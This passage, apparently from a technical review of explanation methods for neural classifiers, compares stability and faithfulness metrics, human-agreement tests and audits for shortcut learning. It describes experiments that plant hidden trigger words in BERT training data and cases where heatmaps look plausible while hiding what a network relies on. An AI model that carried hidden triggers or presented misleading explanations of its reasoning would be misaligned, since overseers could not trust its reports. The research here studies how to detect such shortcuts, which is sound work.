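This is the best argument for a link between stability and faithfulness, and it holds only if the model responds the same way to both images.

### When the model changes its evidence

If the model relies on different evidence for two similar inputs, a correct map must differ between them. For example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) switches from one variable to the other at a tie. Like Agarwal and colleagues, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) object in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* that the Lipschitz estimate ignores such changes in the model's behavior. They propose local surrogate stability (LSS), a score that requires similar maps only where the model behaves similarly.

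LSS treats the numbers in a map as slopes and uses them to build a linear approximation of the model around the input x:

$$E_x(z) = f(x) + \Phi(x)\cdot(z - x)$$

It builds another approximation around a nearby input x′ and compares the two at the midpoint m:

$$\text{LSS}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| < \epsilon} \frac{|E_x(m) - E_{x'}(m)|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

A lower ratio is better. The correct gradients at the two points near the tie had a Lipschitz ratio of 100. For the same points, both approximations give 0.995 at the midpoint, so the LSS ratio is 0.

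Xu-Darme and colleagues scored seven real methods and two fake ones on 50 photographs, using a ResNet-50 and 50 altered copies of each. Fake-CAM, the nearly uniform map from the faithfulness tests, had a perfect Lipschitz score of 0.00. It scored 3.70 on LSS with random noise, the worst of the nine methods.

That is the right result, but it depends on the scale of Fake-CAM's numbers. LSS treats them as slopes, so a value of 1 at almost every pixel means that brightening almost any pixel by one level should raise the output by 1. If we divided the map by 1,000, the heatmap would look identical, but its LSS would probably be close to 0, because random noise hardly changed the network's output. Grad-CAM may have benefited from having small numbers. On copies chosen to lower the output, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad both scored 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.69, which is what we'd expect if the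 numbers in both maps were too small to predict much change. LSS is therefore fair only to methods whose numbers are meant as slopes.

The difference at the midpoint equals the error from using the average of the two maps to predict how the output changes from x to x′. LSS is therefore closer to a faithfulness test over a small neighbourhood than to a stability score, which is why it can detect a fixed map. Because LSS averages the two maps, opposite errors cancel. For f(x) = x, a method that reported a slope of 5 at one point and −3 at the other would have an LSS ratio of 0 for that pair, since the two slopes average to the true slope of 1.

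In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) still use a plain distance between maps but change which inputs count as similar. Their output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average distance over only those nearby inputs for which the model's score for the predicted class is within δ of the original. To find such inputs, they train a separate image generator for every photograph.

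The case against ordinary noise rests partly on one test image. Adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the prediction for about half of the image's noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%. With normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 copies kept the original predicted class. Many networks tolerate more noise than this, so the image may be unusual, but it shows how a test meant for the explanation method can end up testing the network instead.

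OSR fixes less than it seems to. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a large δ so that any score compatible with the same prediction is acceptable, which brings the test close to the older rule of keeping only unchanged predictions. Their printed training formula also conflicts with their definition, because it penalises the generator until the class score has dropped by at least δ, whereas similar inputs should differ by at most δ. More fundamentally, similar scores don't imply similar evidence. One photograph can score 0.9 for "wolf" because of the snow and another because of the muzzle, and OSR would count the difference between two correct maps as a lack of robustness. It would still give a perfect score of 0 to a method that produces the same map for every input.

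Another test checks whether the parts of the input that affect the prediction also affect the map. Hanxiao Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) divides an image into small regions and hides random combinations of them, 5,000 times per image. It estimates how strongly each region affects the prediction and how strongly it affects the map, then computes the rank correlation between the two. A map that ignores the image gets little credit, because no region affects it. But the test hides most of the image at once, so it has the same problem with unfamiliar inputs as deletion. A map could also score well by changing when the right regions are hidden, even if it highlights the wrong pixels.

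### What smoothing does to faithfulness

SmoothGrad's averaging makes maps more stable because two nearly identical inputs have nearly the same cloud of noisy copies. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation ten times the distance between the inputs, the two clouds overlap by 96%, so the averages differ by at most 4% of the range of the raw values. For the rippled function, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 narrows the gradient's range from between 0 and 2 to between 0.99 and 1.01.

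The calculation assumes a very large number of copies. Xu-Darme and colleagues used only 10, and SmoothGrad's average Lipschitz score was 2.99, worse than the plain gradient's 0.64. This is probably because SmoothGrad drew new noise for each image, and the score divided the resulting differences by a very small distance.

Smoothing can also make a map more faithful. When x drops by 0.1, the output of the rippled function falls by 0.098 to 0.102. The smoothed gradient predicts a fall of 0.099 to 0.101, while the raw gradient may predict anything from 0 to 0.2.

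Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing lowers infidelity under certain conditions. The main one, roughly, is that the model's response to a perturbation must vary much less across the noisy copies than the map does. If the response doesn't vary at all, each copy's map gives an estimate of the same number. Smoothing averages these estimates, and the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. Suppose removing a patch lowers the output by 0.30 in every copy, and three copies' maps predict drops of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.36. Their average squared error is 0.028, while their average prediction, 0.32, has a squared error of 0.0004.

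This comparison is with the average map, not with the map for the original input. If the original map was already accurate, averaging it with its neighbours can make it less accurate.

Whether smoothing helps also depends on the size of the change the map is meant to explain. If we raise x from 0 to 0.0001, the rippled function rises by 0.0002. The raw gradient predicts this rise correctly, while the smoothed gradient predicts half of it. Yeh and colleagues show more generally that the raw gradient has the lowest infidelity when features are perturbed one at a time by amounts approaching zero, and that a weighted average of Integrated Gradients maps is best for larger random perturbations. So tests with tiny changes will tend to show that smoothing harms faithfulness, while tests that delete whole patches may show that it helps.

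Too much smoothing removes real structure along with the ripples. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x) and x is 0.1. The gradient is 1, which correctly predicts that the output will fall by 0.1 if x goes to 0. With a noise level of 0.5, nearly half of the noisy copies of x are below zero, where the gradient is 0, so the average gradient is 0.58 and the predicted fall is only 0.058. The smoothed map is far more stable, since it drops from 0.58 to 0.42 when x moves from 0.1 to −0.1, while the original gradient drops from 1 to 0. But the model does stop responding to x below zero, and the smoothed map hides most of that change.

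Smoothing the gradient is the same as explaining a different model. The slope of an average equals the average of the slopes, so with enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a new model whose output is the original network's average output over those copies. Tan and Tian (2023) analyse this kind of replacement in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*. They prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model already has robust explanations. For other models, combining the model with an averaging function, called a kernel, gives strictly more robust explanations, but they are less faithful to the original model.

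A smoothed map is less faithful the more the averaged model differs from the original. For the rippled function, the original and averaged outputs never differ by more than about 0.001, so the smoothed map describes the original model well. For the ReLU example, the original output is 0.10 and the average output over the noisy copies is 0.25, so the map describes a noticeably different function.

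SmoothGrad users can check this on a real network by averaging the network's output over the same noisy copies. For the image that Kiourti and colleagues tested, SmoothGrad's usual noise of 10 to 20% would change nearly every prediction, assuming their pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smoothed explanation of a "wolf" prediction would then come mostly from copies that the network doesn't classify as a wolf.

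*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, but increases it under some assumptions. The paper describes adversarial retraining, which trains the network on deliberately altered inputs, as a way to improve stability and faithfulness at once. Retraining removes small fluctuations from the model itself instead of hiding them in the explanation. However, it produces a new network, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain the one already in use.

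### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured the relation between stability and faithfulness on tables of data. Their faithfulness test is to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanations alone:

1. Compute an explanation for many rows of training data, such as each feature's SHAP value in each row.
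2. For each feature, average the importance numbers over rows with similar feature values. This gives a curve from feature value to effect.
3. For a new row, read each feature's effect off its curve and add the effects up.
4. Compare the result with the model's own prediction on held-out rows, using R², the share of the variation that the rebuilt predictions reproduce.

They applied this to SHAP, LIME and two methods that produce curves directly, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE). A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction as one feature varies, while ALE adds up small local changes in the prediction. On 13 real datasets with four kinds of model, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for ALE, 0.70 for PDP and 0.54 for LIME.

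Selbæk and Hammer also calculated max-sensitivity and other scores for the same explanations. They correlated each score with R² in two ways. One pooled all datasets, models and methods. The other ranked the four methods within each combination of dataset, model and data split, then averaged the correlations over all 1,040 combinations:

| Score | Pooled correlation with R² | Average correlation within a combination |
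|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation (similar to μFidelity) | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Infidelity | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.24 | 0.04 |

The last column matters most to someone choosing a method for a particular model, and max-sensitivity was almost useless there, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.071.

The pooled figure, −0.24, is harder to interpret because Selbæk and Hammer don't say whether a higher max-sensitivity score means a more stable explanation. Lower infidelity is better, so its positive correlations make sense only if they reversed that score. If they also reversed max-sensitivity, the more stable explanations were somewhat less faithful. LIME could produce this pattern because its fitting procedure shrinks its coefficients towards zero, and a map with smaller values changes less in absolute terms but reproduces less of the model's output. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed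 the curves to be rescaled, LIME's R² rose from 0.54 to 0.76.

In another experiment, max-sensitivity looked much better. Selbæk and Hammer damaged each explanation by adding noise to its curves or shuffling the values along them, then checked whether each metric gave the intact version a better score. Max-sensitivity did so 95.8% of the time, nearly as often as faithfulness correlation (98.0%).

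The two results are compatible because both kinds of damage make a curve jagged. A jagged curve gives different effects for nearby feature values, which max-sensitivity detects. If we instead turned every curve upside down, the explanation would be wrong about whether each feature raises or lowers the output, but max-sensitivity would be identical because every change in the map would keep its size. Flattening every curve to half its height would make the explanation worse but improve its max-sensitivity.

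This evidence comes from tables with 5 to 57 columns and only four methods. The rebuilt predictor adds up separate effects, so an explanation gets no credit for describing interactions between features. A near-zero correlation here doesn't rule out a stronger one for image networks.

### A large gain in stability without a gain in faithfulness

Myana and colleagues worked with images. Their method, entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients (ERIG), alters how Integrated Gradients divides the change in output at each step of its path among the pixels. The original method divides it roughly in proportion to the gradients. A variant called IDGI uses the squared gradients. ERIG gives pixel i the share

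$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where gᵢ is the pixel's gradient and τ is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the shares more equal.

Suppose two pixels have gradients of 2 and 1, and a faint change to the image makes both 1.5. IDGI's share for the first pixel falls from 0.80 to 0.50. ERIG's share falls from 0.73 to 0.50 at a temperature of 3, and from 0.525 to 0.50 at a temperature of 30. The map at a temperature of 30 is the most stable, but it gives the least information about which pixel mattered.

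Myana and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet, plus five on photographs of pets. Besides SmoothGrad, they compared ERIG with variants of Integrated Gradients that blur the image step by step (Blur IG) or choose a path through areas with low gradients (Guided IG). These are their results for one network, a ResNet101:

| Method | Max-sensitivity (lower is more stable) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
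|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.00009 | 0.489 | 0.327 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 0.492 | 0.321 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.514 |
| Blur IG | 0.175 | 0.310 | 0.430 |
| Guided IG | 0.372 | 0.381 | 0.577 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 0.395 | 0.388 |

ERIG was over 100 times as stable as IDGI on this network but did slightly worse on both faithfulness tests. Across all eleven networks, it was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method. It led in faithfulness by an average of 0.44% on ImageNet and trailed by 0.40% on the pet photographs.

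If we rank the six methods by stability and by insertion score on each ImageNet network, the average rank correlation is about 0.5, but this positive correlation comes entirely from ERIG and IDGI, which both use squared gradients. Among the other four methods, the average correlation is about −0.6, and on three of the six networks one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. SmoothGrad was the most stable of those four on five networks and had the lowest insertion score on all six.

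Some of ERIG's gain in stability may come from how it scales its numbers. Its shares are positive and add up to 1 across all pixels, so each share is tiny, and so are the changes that max-sensitivity measures. Myana and colleagues also report a relative score that divides by the size of the map. On that score, ERIG's lead over IDGI on ResNet101 shrinks from 116 to about 17 times.

Even the relative score can be improved by adding a constant to every value in a map. A change from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3) is 55% of the map's size, but after adding 10 to every number, the same change is only 2%. Each map still ranks the pixels as before, so insertion and deletion scores stay the same. ERIG adds something like this constant wherever the squared gradients are small compared with the temperature, because every pixel then gets nearly the same share. Myana and colleagues report that the shares become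 concentrated where the output changes quickly, so this can't happen along the whole path. Subtracting each map's average and scaling all maps to the same length before comparing them would show how much of the gain remains.

The temperature experiment is more informative than the comparison between methods because it changes only one setting. Myana and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.001 to 1,000. As it rose, the noise in the maps kept falling, but faithfulness improved only up to a temperature of about 3 and then declined. Some smoothing therefore removed noise that had made the maps less faithful, but further smoothing removed information. A stability score can't show where that loss begins. The researchers warn that lower noise and better stability alone don't guarantee faithfulness.

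### Stability depends on the model and the method together

A stability score describes a model and a method together, so it can't be used to grade the model alone. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, make this argument with three networks that classify chest X-rays. They compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which more of the network's layers can change. The image stays the same and training continues instead of starting again, so this comparison differs from tests of both input stability and retraining stability. They used 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

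They made the maps with Grad-CAM++ and with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately. Their main measure was the intersection over union of the highlighted areas, and they also reported the ordinary correlation between the maps:

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** | 0.368 | 0.345 |
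| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | **0.403** | **0.506** |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two swap places, and ResNet50V2 is last with both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal.

Their table contains a bigger reversal that they don't discuss. ResNet50V2, whose poor overlap they describe as a "universal failure", has the highest correlation under both attribution methods. Overlap depends on the area above a threshold, which they set at 0.2, so two maps that highlight most of the lungs can overlap well even if their patterns differ. Anyone who claims that one network has more stable explanations than another therefore needs to name the similarity measure as well as the attribution method.

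The experiment can't show which maps were faithful. Fine-tuning changed the networks and improved their accuracy, so a faithful method should have shown some change. Perhaps ResNet50V2 started using other parts of the image, and its low overlap correctly reflects that. Elangovan and Ting ask whether such instability comes from the model or the method. Answering that would require hiding the regions where the two maps disagree and seeing how the network responds at each stage.

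### What to infer from a low or high score

A low stability score means that something changed. To find out what, we can first rule out sampling noise, then remove from both inputs the part that the maps disagree about and compare how much the output drops for each.

In the earlier example, the maps for two photographs gave the muzzle scores of 0.40 and 0.05. If removing the muzzle lowers the output by 0.20 in both, neither map predicted the effect correctly, and the method is at fault. If the drops are 0.40 and 0.05, both maps were right, and the low stability score reflects a real change in the model's behavior between the photographs. Gradient maps need to be checked with small changes to the input, because a correct slope can fail to predict the effect of a large change such as removing the muzzle.

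A high stability score doesn't by itself show that an explanation is faithful. It means that the map changed little under the perturbations tested, which can be true of a faithful map of a steady model, a map that is smoothed too much, or a fixed map that ignores the model. The score is more useful once a separate test has shown that the map is accurate for one input. If the map stays the same for a nearby input, and the model also responds in the same way when we remove the same parts, then the map is accurate there too. An auditor who has tested the map for one X-ray could extend the result this way to slightly brighter or noisier versions of that X-ray, but not to a different patient's.

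## Whether human-like explanations are faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human agreement should play no part in judging faithfulness, even though a map that marks what a person would mark is easy to believe. People can't tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations to compare against. Human rationales describe what a model ought to use, so they match a faithful explanation least when the model is wrong, because that explanation should show what caused the error.

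In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to studies that measure whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are random. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also treats persuasiveness, usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities, including for explanations that language models write in prose.

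### Four cases

The wolf classifier from earlier could rely on the muzzle, as a person would, or on the snow. Its map could be right or wrong about this:

| What the network uses | What the map marks | Is the map faithful? | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | Muzzle | Yes | High |
| Muzzle | Snow | No | Low |
| Snow | Snow | Yes | Low |
| Snow | Muzzle | No | High |

Agreement with human explanations depends only on which parts of the image the map marks. If a model uses snow as a shortcut, a faithful map that marks the snow therefore scores worse than a wrong map that leaves it out.

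How much we should learn from a high score depends on how likely the network was to use the muzzle in the first place. Suppose a method's maps are right 80% of the time, and a wrong map always marks the other region:

| Chance that the network uses the muzzle | Chance that the map is right if agreement is high | Chance that the map is right if agreement is low |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
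| 20% | 50% | 94% |

If networks that use the animal and networks that use the snow are equally common, the score is no evidence of whether the map is faithful. If most networks use the snow, high agreement is evidence that the map is unfaithful. These figures are for a method that errs equally often in both directions. A method that favours the middle of the frame will usually err towards the animal, so its high scores are even less reliable.

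### When agreement does test the method

Defenders of human agreement can reply that it works well in the first two cases. If we know that the network uses the muzzle, a map that marks the muzzle is right and one that marks the snow is wrong.

We could know in two ways that a network is using the animal in an image to identify it. The first is to build the training data so that nothing else predicts the label, for example by pasting each animal onto a randomly chosen background. The second is to test the trained network. If it stays accurate when shown only the animal, and drops to chance when shown only the background, it is using the animal. For a single X-ray, we could edit out the abnormality that a radiologist outlined and see whether the diagnosis changes.

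Both approaches need care, because a network may be able to use several kinds of evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier test that used images of dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predicted the label. The test's designers had concluded that a correct map should mark only the background, because the network was accurate when shown only the background. But Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could also be accurate when shown only the animal, so a map that marked the animal might have been correct too.

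Even when the network uses only the animal, it may need just the muzzle, and a faithful map will then score poorly against an outline of the whole body. Much of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument also holds even if the reply is right, because an experiment on the network has to establish which region matters, and the human marks then only show where that region is.

### Planted shortcuts in text

Researchers can study the opposite situation by making a network rely on something that no person would mark. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted made-up words into copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and let those words decide the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

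- a single word that decides the label
- a word that decides the label only if another special word is also present
- a pair of words whose order decides the label

They mixed these texts with the ordinary ones, which made each dataset 20% larger, and trained BERT and an LSTM on the mixture. These networks were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts containing the shortcut. Networks trained only on the ordinary texts were 50% accurate on the new texts, so only the shortcut indicated the correct answer.

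Precision here is the share of a map's top words that belong to the shortcut, counting one word for the single-word shortcut and two for the others. These are the results for long film reviews (Integrated Gradients started from a placeholder word, and LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text):

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
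|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn each word's list of values into one number. For BERT, one is the best method and the other is among the worst. Atanasova and colleagues had also found that, for BERT, the norm agreed with human rationales better than the average did, so human agreement correctly indicated the better method in this case.

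No method was best on both networks, and how well a method did on the single-word shortcut poorly predicted how well it did on the other shortcuts. Gradient times input found the single word every time on the LSTM but only about a third of the words when context mattered.

The scores near 0.50 are harder to interpret because a map typically found one of the two words, but the network may have needed only one. In the ordered pair, whichever word comes first reveals the label, so a network that reads from left to right could ignore the second. To discourage networks from relying on a single word, Bastings and colleagues also added one of the two words to some ordinary texts without changing the label. However, every text in their accuracy check contained the complete shortcut, so the check can't show whether the networks used both words. Deleting one word at a time would show this. All their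 results also come from a single training run per network.

Zhou and colleagues planted an even odder cue in beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, the average was 10.3%. Someone looking at the attention map would probably conclude that the network based its predictions on what the reviews said about the beer.

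### Planted shortcuts in images

For images, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and again assigned the labels at random. They altered the images in one class by blurring, brightening, shifting the hue, or adding noise or a watermark. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 reached over 95% accuracy. Since only the alteration predicted the label, nearly all of the importance in a map should fall in the region where the alteration could appear.

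None of the five methods managed this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its importance inside regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A uniform map would get 40%, so SHAP achieved about half of the possible improvement over it. The methods tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence, even though absence was the evidence for the other class. SHAP also found watermarks more easily when they were more visible, but people are most likely to need a map for cues they would otherwise overlook.

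In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who doesn't know about a shortcut would find it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. To confirm that a network used the tag, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the tag's class. They considered a network to rely on a shortcut if more than 85% switched, and to be normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class.

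When the researchers knew what to look for, attribution maps revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Some maps also gave false alarms, making a normal network appear to use a shortcut. These maps have low human agreement and are wrong, as in the second row of the table of four cases.

A different problem arises when an auditor has only images without the shortcut. On such images, Adebayo and colleagues could not reliably tell the maps of a shortcut network from those of a normal one. The maps may still be accurate, because a network that relies on a tag when one is present may well rely on the bones when there is none. Maps that agree closely with human explanations on ordinary X-rays could then be accurate for those X-rays without revealing what the network does when a tag appears.

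In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Without a hint about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped people detect that the classifier relied on a shortcut. With a hint, the maps still didn't help. Only explanations that measured the effect of a named concept did, and only when the shortcut was visible.

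This seems to conflict with Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment, where explanations led many more students to mention snow. People can easily recognise snow as a possible reason once a map highlights it, but they can't tell from a highlighted background that the blur matters. In his thesis, Fel reports a similar pattern from user tests, in which attribution maps were good enough to reveal biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response to Adebayo and colleagues, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all.

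### Auditing real shortcuts

Planted cues are usually visible, but medical networks can pick up cues that doctors can't see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan, and human marks don't help with these. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) instead compare the network under audit with two others. One learns the same task from data balanced between men and women, and the other learns to predict sex. Their method, OSCAR, divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by average importance for each network and compares the rankings.

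A simple correlation between the audited network and the sex predictor would be misleading, because the disease and the patient's sex may both show up in the same place. One of OSCAR's measures, a partial correlation, allows for this. Suppose the audited network's ranking has a correlation of 0.60 with the sex predictor's and 0.80 with the balanced network's, and those two have a correlation of 0.50 with each other. The partial correlation is

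$$\frac{0.60 - 0.80 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.80^2)(1 - 0.50^2)}} = 0.38$$

The audited network therefore resembles the sex predictor more than its resemblance to the balanced network would explain. Achara and colleagues found that their correlations varied with how strongly the shortcut predicted the label in the training data, across face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. They also reduced the performance gap for the worst-affected groups by weakening the suspicious regions in test images. This is better evidence than the correlations alone because it changes the network's input. But the auditor still has to suspect a particular attribute and have labels for it.

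In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a convincing heatmap accompanies a wrong diagnosis. They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks and compared them with boxes that at least two of three radiologists had agreed on. When a network named the wrong condition, its maps still put more importance on real abnormalities than expected by chance, with a pooled difference of 9.8%. For one network, the maps highlighted the abnormality in 51.4% of the findings it missed.

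These maps may still be faithful. A network can use an abnormal patch of lung and still name the wrong disease, as a trainee doctor can. The study is better evidence that a diagnosis can be wrong even when its explanation agrees with a human's, which is how Zain and colleagues present it.

The "attentive" misses are more doubtful. The maps explained the class that the network ranked highest, so when the network missed an enlarged heart, the map explained some other finding. Every missed enlarged heart counted as attentive, perhaps because a box around the heart is large and central. Even when the networks were right, at most 15.3% of the importance fell inside the boxes.

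### Training a network to match human maps

If accurate networks rely on different evidence from people, one response is to train them to use the same evidence. In their 2022 study of ClickMe, Fel and colleagues proposed the neural harmonizer, which adds a penalty to training when a network's gradient map differs from the human map:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \right\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

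Here g is the network's gradient map and φ is the human map. P_i blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of N sizes, so the two maps have to match in both broad outline and detail. The function z subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. L_class is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and the last term penalizes large weights θ.

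Standardising the maps removes their scale, so the network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking its gradients. It also sets areas of below-average importance to zero. For example, the map (1, 1, 1, 5) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so it becomes (0, 0, 0, 1.73), and so does (10, 10, 10, 50).

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on ImageNet, applying the map penalty only to images that had ClickMe maps. Alignment for a vision transformer (ViT) rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, or from a correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Accuracy also improved for VGG16 and ResNet50 but hardly changed for EfficientNetB0. The gains in alignment carried over to the separate Clicktionary maps.

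The training rewarded alignment, so higher alignment shows that the training worked but isn't evidence that the networks now use what people use. The gain in accuracy is more surprising, though some of it could come from the training recipe. The researchers checked that VGG16 and ResNet50 matched their published accuracy when trained with the same recipe but without the harmonizer. They don't report this check for the ViT, which improved most.

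The best evidence comes from their animal-recognition task, which doesn't involve attribution maps. The harmonized networks' accuracy rose in a more human-like way as more of the important pixels appeared, although the training didn't directly require this. The networks had therefore become better at using the pixels that people mark. But the task hid everything else, so it couldn't show whether the networks had stopped using the background when it was available.

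### What changes when the maps improve

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this directly by planting shortcuts and then training networks with human-style marks. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds, and the networks had to classify the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a colour tint over the whole image. In training, it matched the correct class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, compared with 10% for a random cue with ten classes.

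They compared four additions to ordinary training, all of which used the exact outline of the clothing:

| Addition | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Invariance | Little importance outside the object |
| Alignment | A gradient map with the same shape as the object |
| Sufficiency | The right answer when only the object is visible |
| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all classes when the object is covered |

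Invariance and Alignment act on the map, while Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the training images. The researchers measured the effect on accuracy using a test set in which the shortcut was random, so relying on it no longer helped.

The objectives that acted on the map raised the share of importance on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and improved the maps only modestly. Some of these accuracy gains could be luck, because the researchers tried five strengths for each addition and chose the one with the best accuracy on the same random-shortcut test that they report.

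Dembinsky and colleagues also compared accuracy on images with only the object and images with only the shortcut. Sufficiency gave the clearest shift towards the object when the shortcut was the coloured square or a strongly predictive background, because keeping only the object removes both. It had less effect when the shortcut was the colour tint, which also covers the object. The two map objectives produced smaller and less reliable shifts.

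A map can improve greatly while the network's behaviour hardly changes, possibly because the training penalised gradients, and a network can depend on a cue even where its gradient is zero. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has zero gradient at x = 2, but its value is 1 there and 0 at x = 0. A network could similarly satisfy the Invariance objective while still depending on the coloured square.

The results for the researchers' other maps fit this explanation. The gains were clearest for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and so can detect a cue whose gradient is zero. If the networks had switched to relying on the object, those maps should have shifted to it too. But Integrated Gradients can also detect such a cue, so its improvement suggests that zero gradients don't fully explain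 the gains.

### Why faithfulness scores didn't follow

Neither kind of training reliably improved faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by removing pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and checking after each step whether the prediction was still the same:

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

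Mᵢ is 1 if the prediction stays the same at step i when the most important pixels are removed first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way, but with the least important pixels removed first. A higher Decaying Degradation Score (DDS) is better, and the weight wᵢ makes the early steps count most.

Invariance and Alignment sometimes raised this score for gradient-based maps. Sufficiency often lowered it for ResNet18, one of the two networks tested. When the background shortcut was strongest, Sufficiency improved ResNet18's accuracy and its preference for the object, but the score fell for all six attribution methods.

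In another case, a ResNet18 trained with all four additions to resist the coloured square became more accurate, relied more on the object and had more human-like maps, but its faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps shifted towards the object more than the network's reliance on it did. If so, the maps actually became less faithful while their agreement with human explanations improved.

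The score could also fall without the maps getting worse. If an image is divided into five patches and a network relies entirely on the one with the coloured square, a perfect ranking puts that patch first. The prediction then changes at the first step in one order and only at the last step in the other, so DDS is 1 + 0.512 + 0.216 + 0.064, or 1.79. If, after training, the network relies instead on two patches of the object, either of which is enough, a perfect ranking puts them first and second. The prediction no longer changes at the first step, so DDS is only 0.79. Both rankings are as good as possible, and the score fell only because the new network can use either patch. Comparing scores across networks therefore requires a reference, such as the best score that any ranking could achieve on each network.

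### Training a network to show an acceptable map

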